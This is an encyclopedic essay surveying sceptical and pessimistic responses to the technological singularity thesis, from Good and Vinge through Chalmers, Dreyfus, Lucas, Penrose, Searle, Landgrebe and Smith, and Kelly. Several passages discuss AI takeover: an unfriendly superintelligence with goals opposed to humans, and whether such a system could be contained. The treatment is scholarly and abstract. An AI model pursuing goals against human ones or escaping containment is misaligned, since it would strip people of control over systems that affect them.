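# Critics and pessimists in the debate about the technological singularity

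## What the singularity thesis claims and how it can be rejected

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines begin to improve their own intelligence, soon far surpass humans, and cause a break in human history. The singularity thesis is the claim that this will happen. Sceptics doubt that the singularity will happen, or that it will be fast. Pessimists think that superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, is possible and would probably be bad for humans. Some people are both sceptics and pessimists.

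Critics have not always attacked the same claim, because writers have used "the singularity" for several different ideas since the 1950s. An objection that refutes one of these ideas can fail to apply to another.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers credit von Neumann with the phrase, though Ulam does not record which of the two men chose it. The passage does not mention thinking machines. It follows a remark by von Neumann that civilisation might one day stop caring about abstract science.

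In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine the last invention people would need to make. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so Good was not a pessimist. He also guessed that the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes the neural networks behind today's leading AI systems.

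Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the event in 1983 and gave its best-known statement ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four routes: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He argued for a sudden break by analogy with the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such trials faster still would open a comparable gap between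 themselves and humans.

Vinge also restored Good's condition, left out of many later quotations, that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge thought it would not be that docile, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good had thought the machine more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

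The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience with the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil bases this version on long historical curves of accelerating progress, whereas Good made an argument about a single machine. It also differs in its outcome, in which human minds merge with machines until nobody could tell the two apart. Kurzweil kept to the forecast in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In a passage that Daniel S. Smith quotes on a *Times of Israel* blog, Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people will be free of "the enclosure of our skulls" and on the way to expanding their intelligence millions of times over.

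Some recent versions of the thesis examine which parts of Good's loop AI would have to take over. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI to speed up chip manufacturing as well. Software has the shortest delays because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory.

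### Three schools that do not fit together

By 2007, people had badly confused these ideas with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about superhuman AI since the 1990s, tried to separate them in a short piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He identified three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

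Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that human brains have produced all technical progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong form, nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after superhuman intelligence would be absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level.

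Good and Yudkowsky are proponents of the intelligence explosion thesis. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that if each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process grows like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

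The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the date at which the same forecaster expects smarter-than-human AI. The strong event horizon claim implies that nobody can forecast that far. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too slow, because progress would outpace Moore's law once faster minds took over the research. These two claims also conflict with each other, since someone who thinks everything after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable cannot consistently predict that it will climb to the limits of physics.

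Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) gives a longer list than Yudkowsky's, with nine meanings of the term. One defines the singularity as the point when technological growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. By that definition, a person who expects AI to level off would count as a believer. Several AI executives declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun, but what they were claiming depends on which meaning they had in mind.

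Critics need to specify which argument they are rejecting, because refuting one does not refute the others. Good's self-improvement loop does not depend on a smooth curve, so it survives if Kurzweil's curves are wrong. If the loop turns out to be weak, human engineers might still build a machine that outthinks them, and Vinge's worry about what comes next would remain. Most of the serious criticism has targeted the intelligence explosion, which is central to the singularity thesis as defined above.

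### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the thesis as a formal argument, so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He uses three grades of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. The next grade exceeds the most intelligent human. The third, superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

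1. There will be human-level AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI beyond the most intelligent human will follow soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI beyond the most intelligent human, superintelligence will follow soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, unless something prevents it.

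Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half.

If the "unless" clause covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, the argument would be empty. Chalmers therefore restricts the clause to "defeaters", which stop intelligent systems from using an ability they already have to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban, or a general lack of interest would qualify. A flaw in the machines' ability to improve on themselves would not, so someone who expects such a flaw must reject a premise.

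Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, he takes the brain to be a machine, so if people can simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be a human-level AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Because he measures intelligence here purely by behaviour, doubts about whether a machine would be conscious or really understand anything do not affect the conclusion, since a system that merely acted superintelligent would change the world just as much.

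The second premise depends on whether the method used to build the first human-level AI is easy to improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Similarly, a more faithful copy of a brain in a computer is no more intelligent than the original. But people nearly always find ways to improve programs and learning algorithms, so an AI built this way should soon be followed by a more intelligent one.

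The third premise, Good's explosion, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, and it builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as its human starting point. Chalmers also considers a case where the thesis fails, in which the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keep halving. The machines can then go on improving one another forever, but the total gain will never exceed about 21%. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if the gains do not shrink too quickly.

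Chalmers thinks small differences in ability among humans can lead to large differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, with an average person. The thesis also needs to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He nonetheless considers diminishing returns, where each further gain takes more effort than the last, perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and many later critics have agreed.

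### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Good's argument has no timetable. One comes from a separate argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. He quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, which supposes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are AIs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, in which the formula predicts infinitely many doublings.

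Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-curve. In the table below, all three start at 1 and roughly double in the first two years. The hyperbolic column follows Yudkowsky's timetable, and the logistic column has a ceiling of 100.

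| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 24 |
| 20 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

The exponential and logistic columns are indistinguishable after two years. After four, they differ by only about 3%, less than the error in most measurements of technical progress, but by year 20 the exponential figure is eleven times the logistic one. A run of good data therefore rarely settles an argument between an enthusiast and a sceptic, because each can fit a different curve to the same points.

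Sandberg shows that a small change in the assumptions separates the cases. Suppose the stock of knowledge or ability, X, grows at the rate X′ = gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity in finite time. If φ is below 1, X keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Logistic growth needs a different equation, X′ = c(K − X)X, where c is a constant and K is the total there is to know. Growth slows toward zero as X approaches K.

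Few defenders of the singularity claim that anything physical becomes infinite, though some readers dismiss the thesis on that ground. Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite, but to become so high that the curve would look vertical to an unenhanced human. Chalmers grants that physics sets limits but replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. Sandberg treats an infinity in a growth equation as a sign that the equation will stop applying and that some abrupt change of regime lies ahead, which is still a large claim. Critics would do better to ask where the limits lie and whether growth will slow well before reaching them.

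### What a critic can deny

Chalmers describes three ways the intelligence explosion might fail. There may be no ability that amplifies itself in the way the argument requires. An ability such as programming may amplify itself without improving the abilities people care about, such as science or making peace. Or the necessary abilities may exist but go unused. Chalmers thought the third was the most likely, and singled out the possibility that people might decide against building such machines, or that the machines might decide against building successors. Vinge had already argued that people would not hold back, because every advance in automation gives its owner such a large economic or military advantage that a law against it only guarantees that someone else gets there first.

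All this concerns only whether the explosion will happen. In *The Singularity* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher set out three theses that also cover whether the explosion would be bad and whether anyone could avert it.

The explosion thesis is that each generation of AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. Danaher places it at the top of a scale of four views. The second is that AI will exceed human intelligence without an explosion, the third is that it will only reach the human level, and the fourth is that it will not get even that far. A critic who believes that no machine can match the human mind holds the fourth view, while one who expects diminishing returns may hold the second. The difference between the first two views matters less than it seems to, because, as Danaher points out, many of the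 dangers and benefits of an explosion would also follow from AI that was merely smarter than people.

The unfriendliness thesis is that AI of this kind would very probably have goals opposed to human ones, or act against them. Danaher reports a quick argument that most possible minds do not share human values, so a randomly chosen one probably would not. He objects that nobody builds minds at random. A stronger argument, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom, is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Opponents may reply that more intelligent beings tend to have truer moral beliefs and act on them.

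The inevitability thesis, as Danaher defines it, is that people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI of this kind. The bleak view is that such an AI will come and will have the power to get its way. Others hope that people could confine it, or could steer research towards a friendly AI instead. A third view is that people could avoid building either kind.

Catastrophe follows only if AI surpasses the human level, has unfriendly goals, and cannot be prevented or contained. A critic can avoid that conclusion by denying any one of these three theses. Sceptics usually attack the first and may have no opinion about the other two. Pessimists accept the first, at least as a serious possibility, and argue for the second. Those who campaign for a halt to AI development must reject the third, since their campaign would otherwise have little point.

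A person can be both a sceptic and a pessimist about superintelligence, because how likely it is and how bad it would be are separate questions. Someone who gives it a one in ten chance, and thinks it would end badly in eight cases out of ten, puts the chance of disaster by this route at 8%. Giving it a low probability is also different from dismissing it. Danaher thought that even a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion would deserve serious study.

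Vinge himself came close to being both a critic and a pessimist. In a talk to a conference of enthusiasts, Vinge (2005) called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future barring some other catastrophe. He suggested it might fail to happen if the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so decades of exponential progress in chips would yield only slow, steady improvement in what computers can do. Vinge saw reasons for hope in a transition that took years, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about one that took less than a hundred hours, with no obvious warning.

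## The view that no machine can match the human mind

Vinge's doubt was about how fast software would improve. More radical sceptics hold that no computer will ever match a human mind. If they are right, there will never be a human-level AI to start an intelligence explosion, and the first premise of Chalmers's argument is false.

The first of Chalmers's two arguments for that premise, which he calls the emulation argument, has three steps:

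1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, meaning that they can simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. An emulated brain would be a human-level AI.

Each of the classic objections denies one of these steps. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that the mind is a machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denied that a computer could emulate the mind. John Searle, a philosopher of language and mind, allowed that a computer might reproduce human behaviour but denied that it would then have a mind.

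### Dreyfus on skill and background knowledge

When Hubert Dreyfus began writing about AI in 1965, most researchers in the field were trying to put knowledge into computers as symbols and rules. In their history of the field, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart trace this approach to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had concluded by 1955 that the strings of bits in a computer could stand for anything in the world, and that a program could serve as rules relating those things. On this view, making a machine intelligent meant finding the right symbols and rules.

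In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that human intelligence does not work by following rules. A skilled driver or carpenter does not consult rules, and the step-by-step reasoning that people can report is a small part of what their minds do. Skill also depends on background know-how that comes from having a body, needs and an upbringing among other people. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given an example of the role of background knowledge in 1960. A reader told that a child found a toy box "in the pen" knows that the pen is a playpen, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. A programmer could add a rule about the sizes of boxes and pens, but the machine would then need a second rule for when size matters, and a third for when to apply the second. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could write the background down, because each rule depends on more background.

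Dreyfus also objected to how researchers reasoned from their results. A reviewer of the book noted in The New York Review of Books that he listed numerous cases in which small early successes had led to overconfidence. By 2012 he was making the same complaint about the singularity, using Bar-Hillel's term "first step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that early progress will continue all the way to the goal.

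AI researchers criticized Dreyfus harshly. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of "a budget of fallacies" and mocked his claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since learned to play. Dreyfus was right about the larger question, however, because hand-written rules never produced common sense.

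A rival school had always used statistics and modeled its systems on the brain. It built neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units, so nobody has to write the background down for them. Large language models are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. They pick up much of the background from what people have written, and they correctly interpret the example of the box in the pen.

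This success confirmed Dreyfus's criticism of rules but undermined his general conclusion. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus never denied that the brain might be a mechanism of some other kind, such as a neural network. If it is, engineers can build mechanisms of that kind too. Dreyfus then argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and their physical way of life. Experiments on what disembodied systems can learn can test this prediction. The first step fallacy is a fair warning against extrapolation, but it is no reason to expect progress to stop. Even if AI has passed every point where critics expected it to stop, it may still never match the human mind, but the critics' next prediction deserves less trust.

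### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, based his objection on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. The objection does not depend on any particular method of building AI.

The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules of proof so precise that a machine could apply them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system S that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula G that amounts to the claim "this formula cannot be proved in S". If S proved G, G would be false and S would be inconsistent. So G cannot be proved in S, as it states, and is therefore true.

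Lucas's argument then runs as follows:

1. A computer has a finite number of types of operation and a finite number of starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a formula G that the computer cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the computer cannot. The same holds for every computer, so no computer is a complete model of a human mind.

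An obvious response is to add G to the computer's axioms. Lucas replies that this creates a new computer with a new system, which has its own Gödel formula. So would a program that kept adding such formulas forever. Alan Turing had earlier objected that catching out one machine is only a petty triumph, since another machine could answer the question. Lucas concedes that the question is trivial. But he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better, so he needs only one thing that the mind can do and the machine cannot.

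Most logicians reject the argument at step 3. Gödel did not prove that G is true. He proved that G is true *if* S is consistent, and a suitable S can prove this conditional statement as well as any human can:

S ⊢ Con(S) → G

Here Con(S) is the statement that S is consistent, and ⊢ means "proves". To get from the conditional to G, one must also know Con(S). Gödel's second theorem shows that S cannot prove Con(S) if S is consistent. A person therefore outdoes the machine only by knowing that S is consistent, which the machine cannot prove.

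Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that a simple system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, is consistent. But Lucas's argument depends on a system that would capture everything a human being can prove, and nobody has written one down. If somebody did, it might be as long as a telephone directory, and reading it would not reveal whether it contained a contradiction. Human beings also contradict themselves quite often. Lucas saw the difficulty, and wrote that "at best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are". He answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. But a program can also be built to revise its conclusions when it finds an error, so this does not separate people from machines.

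Penrose revived the argument in two books, the second of which was *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a four-step summary of his later version. Suppose that a formal system F captures my powers of reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is then sound too. I therefore know that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that formula, although it was supposed to contain everything I can know on this assumption. The contradiction is meant to show that I am not F.

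This version depends on the premise "I know that I am sound", which assumes the same self-knowledge that Lucas needed. Without that premise, Gödel's theorems leave open the possibility that a person is a machine that cannot verify its own soundness. Gödel himself did not think that his theorems alone proved that the mind is not a machine.

Even if the argument were sound, it would not refute the singularity thesis. Penrose believes that the brain is a physical system that uses quantum processes no computer can simulate, and that physicists have yet to discover the theory behind them. Chalmers replies that the thesis does not require an AI to be a computer. If brains can use such processes, engineers could eventually build devices that use them too. This reply applies to every critic except those who think that something non-physical drives human behaviour. Chalmers sees little evidence for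 that view but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

### Searle on understanding and competence

Searle's Chinese room is the most famous argument that a computer cannot think, though it does not rule out a computer that can do everything a person does. In a 1990 Scientific American article for a general audience, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. People outside pass in small bunches of symbols, and he looks up their shapes in the book to find which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are questions and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. The rule book corresponds to a program, the baskets to a database and Searle to the computer. Since he follows the program perfectly without understanding Chinese, he concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding.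 A computer works only with the shapes of symbols, which do not determine what the symbols mean.

Critics usually reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole, including the book and the baskets, might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Those who accept the reply think that a second mind that understands Chinese would then be running inside his. Philosophers have argued over this since 1980 without settling it.

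Both sides of the debate over Searle's Chinese room assume that the room's answers are good. Searle's argument concerns understanding, but the singularity thesis requires only competence when intelligence is measured by behaviour, as Chalmers measures it.

Searle applied his argument to the danger from AI in a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine could set out to destroy people only if it had real motives, and that real motives require consciousness. Computers, he wrote, have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He also denied that Deep Blue had played chess against Garry Kasparov in 1997, on the grounds that the computer was not conscious of playing.

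MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the description of Deep Blue but denies that it matters. It gives the example of a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that can crush people. The prisoner's chances depend on which positions the program tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not on whether it is "really" playing chess. The reply also cites a 2012 accident in which faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, with no malice and no consciousness. Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. His definition of superintelligence takes no position on consciousness, and a footnote dismisses the question of "true intentionality", the power of thoughts to be about things, as irrelevant to his concerns. Searle's review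 does not mention either passage.

A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a gap in the reasoning of Searle's review. Searle compares a human mind with a laptop's spell-checker and infers that nobody should ever attribute psychological states to a computer, but the comparison shows at most that spell-checkers have none.

Consciousness would matter to the thesis if competence depended on it. MIRI concedes in its reply that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. Perhaps a machine must be conscious to plan, or to model other minds, as well as a person does. This claim differs from Searle's because it implies that unconscious machines will fail at certain tasks, whereas the Chinese room starts with a machine that succeeds.

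Adriana Braga and Robert Logan, who study media and communication, argue in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017) that no computer can match the human mind. The paper is the lead essay in *AI and the Singularity* (2020), a collection they edited. In their view, computers lack qualities such as curiosity, imagination, emotion, values, wisdom and humour, and they trace all these gaps to the lack of a self. They follow the anthropologist Terrence Deacon in defining information as being about something, for someone and towards some end. Since a computer has no self, nothing is information *for* it, and it handles signals without knowing what it knows. They call it a "figure" without a "ground", terms from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, because it performs logic without the experience and purposes that give human logic its point.

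In their essay, Braga and Logan admit that their list is subjective and that one of their aims is to stop people from lowering the standard for intelligence until machines can meet it. They describe human and machine intelligence as so different that ranking them is like comparing apples and oranges. If so, nobody can say that machines will always rank lower. Their main practical example, from a later editorial, is the detection of gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. Automated software missed the signal at one observatory because of a glitch, and a scientist, Reed Essick, found it by checking the data by hand. The case shows that people should not have trusted that software alone, but it is weak evidence for the editorial's conclusion that AI "will never entirely replace human intelligence".

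### Landgrebe and Smith against brain emulation

The newest of these arguments is mathematical. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so they do not appeal to a soul or to undiscovered forces. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their claim is that no one will ever build a machine with the general abilities even of a crow. In outline:

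1. The only way to build a human-level AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No such model is possible for a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible. The singularity would require one, so it is impossible too.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. In a complex system, as they use the term, many elements interact in ways that keep changing. Averages over time lose essential information, and what happens next depends on much more than the last step or two. Past data are therefore a poor sample of the future, and a program that learns from data has nothing reliable to learn from. Turbulence is one of their main examples, and a later article, *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, adds the climate. They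 compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that getting round the obstacle would take a discovery more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes the remark "We are not holding our breath".

This view contradicts the second step of the emulation argument. Chalmers holds that the brain consists of physical processes, and that people can simulate physical processes as closely as they like, given enough computing power. He does not claim that emulating a brain will be easy, and he suspects that most neuroscientists find Kurzweil's dates for it too optimistic.

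One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples supports Chalmers's argument. They cite the n-body problem, finding a general formula for the motion of several bodies that attract one another, as a case of mathematical impossibility. Yet engineers calculate such motions numerically, step by step, accurately enough to land spacecraft on Mars, so the lack of an exact solution does not rule out a good simulation. Unpredictability does not rule one out either. A weather simulation soon departs from the actual weather but still produces realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated brain would only have to behave as some person might, not predict what a particular person will say next week.

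William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, observes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that human intelligence covers a range, and that an AI needs only to get within it. People are imperfect drivers, so a self-driving car does not need mathematically perfect reliability to match them. He also finds that Landgrebe and Smith never prove the impossibility they assert. Their argument shows at most that the known kinds of model will not work, and someone might find another kind. They come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively, which would make step 3 true by definition and leave step 4 needing far more support. The textbook on complex systems that they rely on most rejects the view that such systems are beyond understanding, and calls them "algorithmic".

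Step 1 is also open to doubt, since aeroplanes fly without emulating birds. Language offers a test because, according to Rapaport, the book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. One of its sections is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". ChatGPT appeared the year the book was published. The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keeps the core argument unchanged and extends it to large language models. Those models have real limits, but they hold conversations that the first edition gave readers no reason to expect, and nobody built them by emulating a brain.

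### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 change

In 2026, AI systems solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September, *Live Science* reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Common Dreams described the alarm that followed among politicians and AI researchers.

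People had some part in both results. Alpöge worked alongside Claude. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Regardless of who deserves credit for the ideas, the machines did mathematics of a kind that only a few people could have attempted.

The results weaken part of Dreyfus's argument, because systems without bodies produced proofs in a field that relies heavily on the trained intuition he thought rules could not capture. The proofs do not test his claims about physical skill and everyday coping.

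The new proofs do not refute Lucas's argument as he stated it. He expected machines to surpass people in many respects and predicted only that a machine would fail to prove its own Gödel formula. The axioms behind the new proofs have a Gödel formula too, but so do the axioms that human mathematicians use. Penrose's position is harder to maintain. He held that mathematical understanding depends on something no computation can reproduce, and ordinary digital computers have now done work that people would have cited as a prime example of such understanding. He could reply that the models learned from centuries of human mathematics, but every human mathematician learns from it too.

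Landgrebe and Smith have a possible defence, because they always accepted that AI could excel where strict rules define success, as in Go, and strict rules determine whether a proof is valid. The Navier–Stokes equations are also the standard description of turbulence, but the new proof does not help anyone predict a turbulent flow, so it does not affect their claim about complex systems. The proof does count against the claim that only an emulated brain could do intellectual work at the human level. The searches that led to these proofs had no rule for finding the right idea, and neither used a model of the brain.

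Searle's argument is unaffected. With enough time and paper, he could in principle have carried out all of Claude's calculations by hand and passed an equally valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis out of the room without knowing what a prime number is.

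## The view that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising

Lucas, Penrose and Searle asked whether a machine could match a human mind. Other sceptics think intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, not a single quantity that a machine could have more of, so it makes little sense to ask whether a machine or a human is smarter. If they are right, "superintelligence" is badly defined, and so is the idea of an explosion in which intelligence keeps multiplying.

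People who expect rapid progress often write as if intelligence were a single quantity. The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* gives two examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. By extending this trend, he arrived at human-level AI by 2027. Both claims require a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence, and the essay objects that nobody has shown that such a scale exists.

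### Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known version of the objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He listed five assumptions he found behind the fear of a machine takeover and rejected all of them.

Kelly disputes the assumption that AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no human can do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Neither has a natural place on the ladder people picture, which rises from insects through chimpanzees, ordinary humans and geniuses to machines at the top.

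A few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, Garfinkel and colleagues (2017) parodied this kind of reasoning in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which purports to prove that no machine will ever be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions too, and a snake is longer than a person but not as tall. The phrase "larger than a human" is still meaningful, since a cruise ship is larger than a human.

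The joke works because the ship is bigger by any measure anyone would use. Similarly, one mind is smarter than another if it does better at every task that matters, even without a common scale. Superintelligence in the usual sense requires only this, so Kelly's point about dimensions does not make the idea meaningless. To rule superintelligence out, he has to show that no machine will ever be ahead on nearly all the dimensions at once.

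To support this, he disputes the assumption that AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like our own. He says human minds are a particular mixture of abilities that suited our ancestors, rather than general-purpose. Engineers know they cannot optimize everything at once, so he expects a machine that does many things to do each of them less well than a specialized one. That is true when resources are fixed. With more resources, everything can improve together, as a modern phone takes better pictures than an early digital camera while also doing many other jobs. Similarly, the language models that write the best code are also among the best translators. Even if specialized machines outperform a general one at every task, the general one could still outperform people at all of them.

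Kelly also doubts that anyone can make human intelligence in silicon at a reasonable cost. He suspects that only something very like brain tissue would think very much like a person at the same speed. This may be true, but it is an odd objection given the rest of his essay. He expects AIs to be useful because they think in alien ways, and an alien mind can surpass a human one without resembling it.

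Kelly disputes the assumption that intelligence can grow without limit. He observes that no other physical quantity is known to be infinite, and asks why the limit should be far above human intelligence rather than close to it. Chalmers accepts that there is a limit. There are reasons to think it is not close. The human brain had to evolve to run on about 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, constraints that engineers don't face. In chess and Go, where strength is easy to measure, the best humans turned out to be well short of what was possible.

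The last of the five assumptions is that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. Kelly calls this "thinkism". He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by thought alone, because someone has to run experiments, which take time. Here he disputes how much intelligence achieves rather than what it is, so a person could accept this objection and still agree that machines will become far smarter than people.

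### Chollet and the no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. He argues that intelligence is always tied to a situation. Evolution shaped the human brain for a human body and a human way of life, and he suggests that a human brain in an octopus at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive more than a few days. He adds that most of what people call their intelligence is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and other people. A brain that grew up without these would achieve very little, and Chollet infers that a much better brain in today's surroundings would not achieve much more than people do now. He points out that most people with extremely high IQ scores do nothing remarkable.

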